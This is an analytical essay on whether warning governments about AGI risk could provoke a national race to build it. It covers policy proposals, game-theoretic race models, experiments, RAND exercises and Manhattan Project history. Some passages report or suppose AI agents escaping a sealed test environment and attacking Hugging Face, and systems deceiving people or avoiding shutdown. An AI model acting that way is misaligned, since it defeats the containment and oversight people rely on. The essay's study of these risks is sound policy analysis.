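Aschenbrenner's safety argument for the Project works only if its leaders would use their lead to slow down, and nothing in his proposal would require them to. He also argues that by the time governments were alarmed enough about AGI to take safety seriously, they would have realised that economic and military dominance was at stake. Advocates who hesitate to warn governments fear exactly this realisation, but Aschenbrenner treats it as a reason to win the race.

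### Gladstone AI's two reports

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which studies AI security risks, spent a year working out how a national project might operate. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces veterans, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They avoided choosing between nationalisation, contracts and looser incentives, and intended many of their recommendations to apply even if the government never started a project.

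The firm had already written a report on AI risks for the State Department, published in March 2024. During that research, laboratory employees said that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models and that executives had shut down calls for better security. One researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a laboratory tour and asked him to recommend nationalising the most advanced AI research. The authors later wrote that this would have been extreme, particularly at the time. By April 2025 they had moved from describing a danger to considering which department should own a national superintelligence project, although they say that some AI insiders were asking for a state programme from the start.

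They concluded that the Department of Energy was the most likely owner because of its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research. The government would therefore supervise the companies and closely watch security, control of the AI, and who could give it orders.

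Companies would also have to provide most of the money. The largest cloud providers expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget. One proposal would let investors earn returns from any models the project could safely sell, while taxpayers paid for security, oversight and research on control.

The project could not be fully secret, because a data centre of that size would use too much electricity to hide. The authors expected China to find out at once, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. They did not think defence alone would be enough. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of a data centre, and the site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months. They proposed combining better protection with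 operations to sabotage and delay Chinese projects, and acknowledged that this could cause escalation.

They took loss of control much more seriously than the Commission did. They wanted a full-time official who would report directly to the project's leaders on whether its AI was slipping out of control, legal protection for researchers who raised concerns, and the power to halt development if the evidence looked bad. They also wanted the United States to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all.

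Readers cannot check much of the evidence, because most interviewees are anonymous and the authors blacked out many passages. Their claim that the race has already begun also rests on weak evidence. One piece is a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. Another is a report that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. Both are consistent with a government that wants a strong AI industry and worries about losing trade secrets, and neither shows that it is pursuing superintelligence.

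### Hammond's project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond proposed a different kind of Manhattan Project 18 months before the Commission called for its own. In an essay for Politico, and then in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he called for a joint venture that would force the leading companies to work together on making AI safe, partly to prevent an arms race between them.

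He suggested sorting AI research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could carry on with ordinary products. Anyone building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. The largest and riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres with no connection to the internet, to keep an AI from escaping. Academic researchers would get access to large models to study their inner workings.

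Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including ones that might be dangerous, to learn years in advance what they could do. He did not want to slow AI down. He noted that even the highest estimate for training GPT-4, $200 million, was less than 1% of the cost of the original Manhattan Project, so a few billion dollars would pay for models well ahead of commercial ones. He admitted that his project might accidentally produce a superintelligence, but he preferred to take that risk in a controlled setting, where researchers might catch a hostile system early and have solid grounds for shutting the work down.

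Hammond's project has state direction and some secrecy, and it would concentrate the riskiest research in one place. It falls outside the definition only because its aim is to understand and control powerful AI, not to beat a rival. But a foreign intelligence agency would see American officials building the world's most powerful models at secret sites, and might not believe that this was the aim. Hammond's successors could also change the aim without building anything new.

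### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order creating an effort to use AI to speed up scientific research. The order begins by describing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The rest is mostly about laboratories and data.

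The energy secretary runs the Genesis Mission under the general leadership of the president's science adviser. He has to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific datasets to train specialised models and AI agents that can plan and test experiments. The order gave him 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working system on at least one. The Department of Energy's stated goal was to double scientific productivity (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*).

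The state directs the mission, but Trump did not concentrate new resources on it. Much of the work is "subject to available appropriations", meaning agencies can do only what Congress has already funded. Scientific American pointed out that the order set no budget and came amid deep cuts to federal research grants. The order does not mention AGI. It requires classification and strict vetting where necessary, but it also invites universities and companies to take part and asks officials to look for international partners.

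The White House now evidently uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by claiming that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and presents the Genesis Mission as its flagship scientific programme, but it also uses the term for school lessons and a competition for pupils. The slogan is therefore poor evidence that Genesis now aims at AI far beyond human ability, though a reader in Beijing could easily take it literally.

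### The Commission's own text

The Commission's 2024 recommendation meets the test of aim, and the long contracts and DX rating it proposed would concentrate resources. It did not specify who would direct the work or whether the work would be secret, so a president who accepted it could have built either a large purchasing programme or something like Aschenbrenner's Project.

### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

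In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful on one point. In both cases a single person can make a decision that affects millions. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can release a powerful model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company executives answer mainly to investors.

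Aschenbrenner and Gibbons both worry about leaving decisions about superintelligence to company executives. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal, and concludes that the government must take charge of superintelligence. Gibbons concludes that the government should regulate every developer and, if necessary, delay the release of new models. The nuclear comparison supports the claim that executives should not decide alone, but it does not show that a government should build AGI itself.

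The Manhattan Project comparison works less well for safety. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons and design them so that nobody can fire them by accident or without permission. But companies make money from AI by spreading it widely, as Gibbons noted in the same War on the Rocks article. She also described how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way out of a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for their task. Nuclear weapons do not pose this risk. A secret, guarded site would therefore protect better against spies than against the AI system inside it.

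Theft would also matter more than it did in the original Manhattan Project. A spy who stole a bomb design still had to produce the fissile material, which was the hard part. According to an analysis in Foreign Affairs summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, inspectors can track nuclear materials, but people can copy and adapt AI models. A thief with a finished model would need only enough chips to run it, so the country that had raced to build it could quickly lose its lead.

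A commentary in the Indian newspaper Mint adds that the US government started the atomic project, oversaw it and understood the science. But private companies lead AI development, and a former AI lab researcher told Gladstone AI that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Officials who took over the work would depend heavily on the executives they were replacing.

*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the analogy, emphasising that the Army built the secret cities and secured the facilities where scientists could make the bomb. This partly answers the Mint objection, because the Army did not need to understand physics better than the physicists did. A government could likewise provide land, power and protection for AI researchers who knew far more than it did. But guarding the facilities would not solve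 the problem of controlling the AI.

The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies the project's real lessons as talent and steady research funding. A government could follow that advice by funding universities, without building secret sites or racing to AGI.

### Which cases pass

| Case | State direction | Concentration of resources | Aim of getting AGI first | Secrecy |
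|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gladstone AI's national project | Yes, through supervision | Yes | Yes, with an option to stop | Yes, though its existence would be known |
| The Commission's programme | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Not requested |
| Hammond's safety project | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Genesis Mission | Yes | No | No | Only where security requires it |

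Only Aschenbrenner's Project and the national project that Gladstone AI outlined pass all four tests. The Commission's programme passes two and might have passed the others, depending on how a president carried it out. Hammond's project would need only a new aim and more money to become a race. The Genesis Mission is the only one of the five that a government has started. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it fully passes only the test of state direction.

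## Why a warning of danger can be heard as a promise of power

Advocates who hesitate to brief governments fear that officials will act on the news that AGI is near and powerful but put off dealing with the danger. A warning could have this effect even if it were entirely true.

### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard. The bare idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission is an idea hazard, because a capable developer can work out the details. Drawing attention to a particularly potent idea or piece of data can create an attention hazard, even if the information is already public.

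Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the best one. If a country's defence experts talk mostly about viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. Discussing an idea that is already published can therefore do further harm. Clumsy attempts to hide it can also backfire, because people assume secrets are valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

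Defence officials also have to choose which of many options to pursue, though they are not looking for ways to do harm. Quantum computers, hypersonic missiles, drones and shipbuilding all compete for their money and time. If a respected AI scientist tells them that AGI could decide the balance of power, AGI moves up their list, even if they had already read about it. The warning may also persuade them more than a company's sales pitch would, because the scientist is clearly not trying to sell them AGI.

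The hazard shrinks as a subject becomes better known, so a private briefing in early 2023 could have drawn far more new attention to AGI than one in late 2026. Bostrom did not weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of information, and he hoped that studying existential risks would, on balance, reduce them. His concept explains how officials might come to focus on AGI, but not why they would disregard the danger.

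### Why officials might disregard the danger

National security officials are responsible for learning what rival states can do and staying ahead of them. They have agencies, budgets and procedures for responding if China may soon have a powerful weapon, but much less to work with if the threat is an American company losing control of its own system. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists found that the US government had invested heavily in AI but had no robust contingency plans for future systems that might create systemic risks. An official who accepted the whole warning might therefore find it easier to act on the part about China.

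In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) claims that governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check what governments think in private, but Aguirre's account of their mistake does not depend on it. He argues that countries and companies equate intelligence with power and expect to hold that power themselves, when AGI would absorb power rather than grant it to its makers.

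The word "powerful" may contribute to the confusion. A powerful missile does what its crew intends, and officials may imagine AGI the same way. Safety advocates who call AGI powerful often mean that it could pursue its own aims against human resistance. An official and an adviser could therefore agree that AGI will be powerful, while the official thinks the government would hold that power and the adviser thinks the AGI might.

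Even an official who cares only about military strength has a reason to hesitate. Bostrom points out that a country with a large lead may lose by racing, because its discoveries leak and its rivals soon have the new weapon too. He suggests that a state already far superior in conventional weapons might be unwise to rush to a fission bomb long before its enemies could build one. But this argument will not persuade officials who believe their rival is close behind.

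Military planners tend to believe that a rival is close to AGI, or at least to plan as if it were, because their job is to prepare for the worst. Kuiken advised his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them, and an official who thinks like him may take "AGI is near" to mean that China is near it. Career incentives may encourage this habit, since superiors will probably blame an analyst who missed a rival's programme and are less likely to punish one who exaggerated it.

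The missile gap, which Lovely compared to talk of a Chinese race to AGI, shows how expensive such errors can be. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), American officials learned in 1961 that they had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, which had four intercontinental missiles to their 40. The United States kept building missiles anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

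In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. AGI might never allow a state to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in one strike, but a government that feared such a strike could still attack first. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes a similar point in the same collection about a state that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. A warning that exaggerates AGI's military power could therefore do harm even if AGI never has that power.

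Experts also agree more about AI's usefulness than about its danger. Even those who think of AI as a normal technology compare it to steam power or electricity, which no government would want to do without. Whether AI could escape human control is much more controversial, so an official who warns a minister about it will have to defend the claim, but will meet little opposition when saying that AI matters for national strength. A government can also want a technology without expecting it to give a decisive strategic advantage.

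Officials may also worry about their reputations. Bostrom describes a signalling hazard, in which serious scholars avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear being taken for cranks. Officials could have the same fear about raising rogue AI, but not about raising Chinese competition. Real incidents should reduce the embarrassment, because an official who warns of the danger can now cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as well as theoretical arguments.

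People who accept that AI could escape control may still see this as an engineering problem, the kind governments solve with money, talented people and a deadline. At the Federation of American Scientists' September 2025 forum with members of Congress, participants pointed out that the government would not deploy an unreliable weapon and asked for a similar standard for AI. The request is sensible, but it makes loss of control sound like a fault engineers can fix before delivery.

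A harder problem, according to the participants, is that the growing capability, generality and autonomy that make advanced AI valuable also make it dangerous. A system pursuing goals in a competitive environment might deceive people or avoid being shut down if that helped it to continue. If they are right, a programme to build more capable AI would increase the danger unless research on control kept up.

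The forum is also evidence that people can take AGI seriously without wanting a race. About 80 people from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society attended. They wanted the government to prepare for more advanced AI, but scepticism about a "Manhattan Project for AI" came up repeatedly. Panellists thought a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might be counterproductive, because AI research is largely open, global and private.

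The Future of Life Institute, which opposes a race, helped organise the event, so the guests may have been more sceptical than officials in general. The guests also spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed, so readers cannot tell whether the sceptics worked in government.

### A model of the race

If officials decide to race, the danger depends on how much safety the competitors give up to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

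1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu). It measures how good the team is at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI and wins.
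4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing one.
5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

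The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader has an advantage *D* and a safety level *s*. The trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth almost that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team will hold back as long as *s* − *D* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can therefore choose complete safety. Otherwise it can choose a safety level of *D*/*e*, which leaves a 1 − *D*/*e* chance of disaster.

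If *D* is 0.2 and *e* is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 in this second case, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the rival, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25, so the rival would overtake.

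In this example, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster by a quarter, even though neither team gets better at building AI or making it safe. A warning could raise that chance if it persuaded officials that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. Scott Bessent came close to this view when he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

The risk also depends on the number of teams. If *e* is 1, μ is 2 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to merge. A national project that combined several companies might reduce the danger, but would increase it if it led a rival state to enter the race or become more hostile.

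### What the competitors know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger generally rises when teams know more about capabilities. They compared a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, with one in which each team knows only its own, and one in which everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
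|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team can tell whether it is behind and needs to take risks. When enmity is high, shared knowledge is the most dangerous, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, and close rivals are common. Private knowledge, where teams know only their own capability, is less dangerous because the weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When enmity is low and μ is small, meaning that skill counts for little compared with taking risks, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

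The harmful information in this finding is about how capable the competitors are, so the finding does not apply to every warning. A briefing on how close Chinese laboratories are to American ones would provide that information, but a briefing on how AI could escape control would not.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck in a model of two states, where a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and about 88% if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, their results match those of the earlier model.

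They found that states usually take more risks when a race is more decisive, since a small gain in speed then brings a much better chance of victory. They also found that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. If states discover that they are far apart, the one behind has little to gain from recklessness and both can be more careful. If they discover that they are close, both cut corners. In one case they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached about 6, and more dangerous after that. Knowing nobody's capability was always at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

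Emery-Xu and colleagues used the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, to illustrate what happens when a state learns that it is close behind a rival. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he pushed ahead with the delayed Vanguard project, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months later. The case fits the researchers' model but does not test it, because they chose it as an illustration.

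They suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive. If so, an adviser who says that AGI will arrive within two years, and that the first country to get it will dominate the rest, gives officials two reasons to cut corners. An adviser who thinks the advantage would be gradual should say so, because this would make the race look less decisive.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states deploy risky technologies. In the model, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile to its rival waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Raising hostility may therefore remove this restraint.

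### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, assume that every competitor already understands how a lower safety level raises the chance of disaster, so a warning has no underestimate to correct. Their competitors also cannot agree not to race. But a real warning can make officials believe the race is more dangerous, which gives them a reason not to race.

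Suppose an official values winning the race safely at 1, an agreement under which nobody builds AGI at 0.4, and both losing the race and a disaster at 0. If the official thinks that AGI carries no risk of disaster and that each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.5, and the official prefers it to the agreement. If a briefing persuades the official that the winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, racing is worth only 0.35, and the official prefers the agreement. The official would switch from racing to the agreement once the estimated chance of disaster rose above 20%.

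The official would still race if the other side refused to stop, because 0.35 is better than losing for certain. A warning about danger may therefore persuade officials to support a treaty but not to stop alone. The warning would do more good if the adviser could also explain how each side would check that the other had stopped.

Some newer models include the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends partly on whether superintelligence is possible and how much the first country to build it would gain. If the risk outweighs the prize, each government's self-interest can favour a moratorium. The 15% is an assumption, but it shows what an official would have to believe for restraint to make sense. Root's RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*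 (2026), also found that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first. Governments that believed the whole warning could get stuck in the same way.

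### Experiments with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race, analysing the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and gave it a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won a prize.

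A winner who had made Unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the task. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

The planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups found no significant difference in how often participants chose Unsafe. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's behaviour did. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

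These results fit the fear that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the danger. But participants did not completely ignore the danger, since the most common rate of Unsafe play was lower in the 90% group. The researchers had not planned the analyses behind the findings about rivals in advance, and they warn against treating those findings as proof of cause and effect.

The experiment differs greatly from a government briefing. The participants were not officials, and 44% of them were South African. They risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could also harm the rival and everyone else. They knew the size of the risk exactly, while officials have to decide which experts to believe. Every participant was in a race from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning would make someone begin one.

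### Exercises with officials

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has run "Day After AGI" exercises with people closer to the real decisions. Participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that each scenario combines an acute crisis for American security with a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends a response.

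*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which the committee had to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players faced loss of control directly, so they did not have to imagine it from a briefing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. Their scenario was a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, not a race to AGI.

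Girven, of RAND, reported 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, more than 1,400 hours of play in total. RAND has since run hundreds. He described their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness", so it would be unfair to treat them as forecasts of what a real committee would do.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals had exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the officials' own government, to carry out cyberattacks. Responding to this misuse is a different problem from responding to a rival's progress towards AGI.

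In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise on AI scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios. The organisers called their findings preliminary. Their recommendation shows that people can take short timelines seriously and ask for preparation, but the players may have wanted something else, since the organisers wrote it.

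*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the impressions of the people who run *Intelligence Rising*, a game about race dynamics in which players explore many possible paths to advanced AI. They noticed that players had widely different ideas about how AI might progress, and they said that they themselves swung between optimism and pessimism about the outcome. These impressions come from experienced observers, not from a controlled test.

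None of these exercises or experiments isolates the effect of a warning. The players begin in a crisis or race scripted by the designers, and there is no comparison group of similar players who heard nothing about AGI. Researchers could test the worry more directly by randomly assigning officials to three groups. One would hear only that AGI is near and powerful, another would also hear how its developers could lose control, and a third would get no briefing. Researchers would then ask all three groups whether they supported a crash programme, stricter safety rules or talks with China. If the officials told about loss of control supported a crash programme much less than those told only that AGI is near and powerful, advisers would have good reason to explain loss of control in detail. If those two groups answered alike, and both favoured the programme more than the group with no briefing,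 the case for staying silent would be stronger.

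## Scientists' warnings that led to weapons programmes, and some that did not

No researcher has run an experiment on how officials respond to warnings about AGI, but scientists have warned governments about dangerous technology many times, and historians have traced what followed. The best-known warning is Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, who initiated Einstein's letter, tried secrecy first. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus struck by a particle releases two more that strike other nuclei. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he told the British government that there was a small but real chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, and persuaded it to keep his patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one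 or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made Szilard's idea of a chain reaction far more plausible. Early in 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, and his friends asked American, British and French physicists to hold back papers on how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. The Americans and the British were willing. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and thought a news agency had already made the news public. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

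George Thomson, a British physicist, read the French paper by Joliot's team and decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official uranium research in both countries. Joliot's team had not tried to warn anybody, but competent physicists could see what the result meant, and several told their governments at once.

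After failing to keep the secret, Szilard turned to the American government. He and two other Hungarian refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. The letter said that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and might make powerful bombs possible (Einstein, 1939, *Einstein-Szilard Letter*). It also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it (Department of Energy, *August 2, 1939*), and it urged Roosevelt to consider an American programme.

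Alexander Sachs, who had agreed to deliver the letter, waited until 11 October so he could read it to Roosevelt in person. He added his own remarks about the danger of the research in German hands, according to the Library of Congress (2020). Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told an aide that the matter required action.

Einstein's letter warned Roosevelt about a German bomb and urged American research, and he understood both points. The government responded by building a weapon, but this was not a case of the partly understood warning feared by advocates who hesitate to alert governments to AGI.

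The letter's immediate effect was small. Roosevelt replied that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (*President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). In November its members recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. After that, Weart writes, the board was "all but inactive". At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, Szilard asked for help with secrecy, and an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

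The committee had no reason to think a bomb was practical until physicists in Britain supplied one. Before 1940 most physicists thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, if it was possible at all. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in England, calculated that a factory could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, to make a bomb. A British government committee called MAUD reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt approved a full programme on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit and two months before the United States entered the war.

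The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History mentions the MAUD report but calls the Einstein letter "vital". OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 as only the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. OSTI's judgement better fits the two years of slow progress that followed. Einstein's fame and the fear of Hitler got the physicists a committee, but they got a programme only after scientists calculated that a bomb could work. The British would probably have sent their findings to Washington even if Einstein had never written, though officials there might have taken longer to act on them.

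### What the Germans were doing

The physicists had reason to believe that Germany was ahead. German chemists had done the experiments that revealed fission, and many of the refugees among the physicists had worked with the scientists most likely to build a bomb for Hitler.

Some Germans feared an American lead in the same way. Werner Heisenberg, the principal scientist in the German uranium project, later wrote that news of American military funding for atomic research reached Germany at about the time war broke out and changed how the Nazi government saw nuclear physics. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that no such funding existed yet, so if Heisenberg remembered correctly, German officials were reacting to an American bomb project that had not begun.

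Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, writes in *Are you really in a race?* that Hitler decided against a crash atomic bomb programme in June 1942 for three reasons. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. And Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.

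Heisenberg's doubt is the closest parallel in this history to the fear of losing control of AGI, because the danger threatened the people building the weapon. The Germans held back, but the cost and delay alone might have stopped them.

A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and German experiments had also wrongly suggested that carbon absorbed too many. The Germans turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured carbon correctly in New York. Fermi wanted to publish, and kept the result secret only because a senior colleague, under pressure from Szilard, asked him to. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is good evidence for keeping a technical result from a rival, but it has little bearing on whether to keep a warning from one's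 own government.

Einstein later said he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in his memoir, *Rotblat Account*, a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. By the end of that year it was clear to Rotblat that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. An intelligence officer produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the officer conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

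The reason Rotblat's colleagues most often gave him for staying was that they wanted to see whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The case suggests that a project started for one reason may be hard to stop when that reason disappears.

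### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940, without government involvement, American physicists finally achieved the secrecy that Szilard had wanted. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee withheld the sensitive ones.

By 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, could find nothing about fission in recent American, British or German journals. He concluded that scientists abroad were working in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin, asking him to take up the uranium problem and complaining that officials had ignored his earlier letters, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990).

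In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the military use of atomic energy more than a year before Flyorov did, but leading Moscow scientists criticised the idea.

Stalin started a small programme around the end of 1942, after asking four senior scientists whether a bomb was possible within a few years. It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter influenced him. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it may have played some role. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project in The New York Review of Books, the letter would probably not have been enough by itself, because Soviet intelligence had obtained the MAUD report, almost certainly from the British spy John Cairncross. Stalin also had reports of a German project. He did not order a crash programme until August 1945, after Hiroshima, and Soviet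 scientists tested their first bomb four years later.

Stalin's decisions followed the same pattern as Roosevelt's. A scientist's letter may have drawn some attention to the subject, and evidence that a bomb was feasible led each leader to start a programme. In both countries that evidence came from the MAUD committee, whose members had meant it only for their own side.

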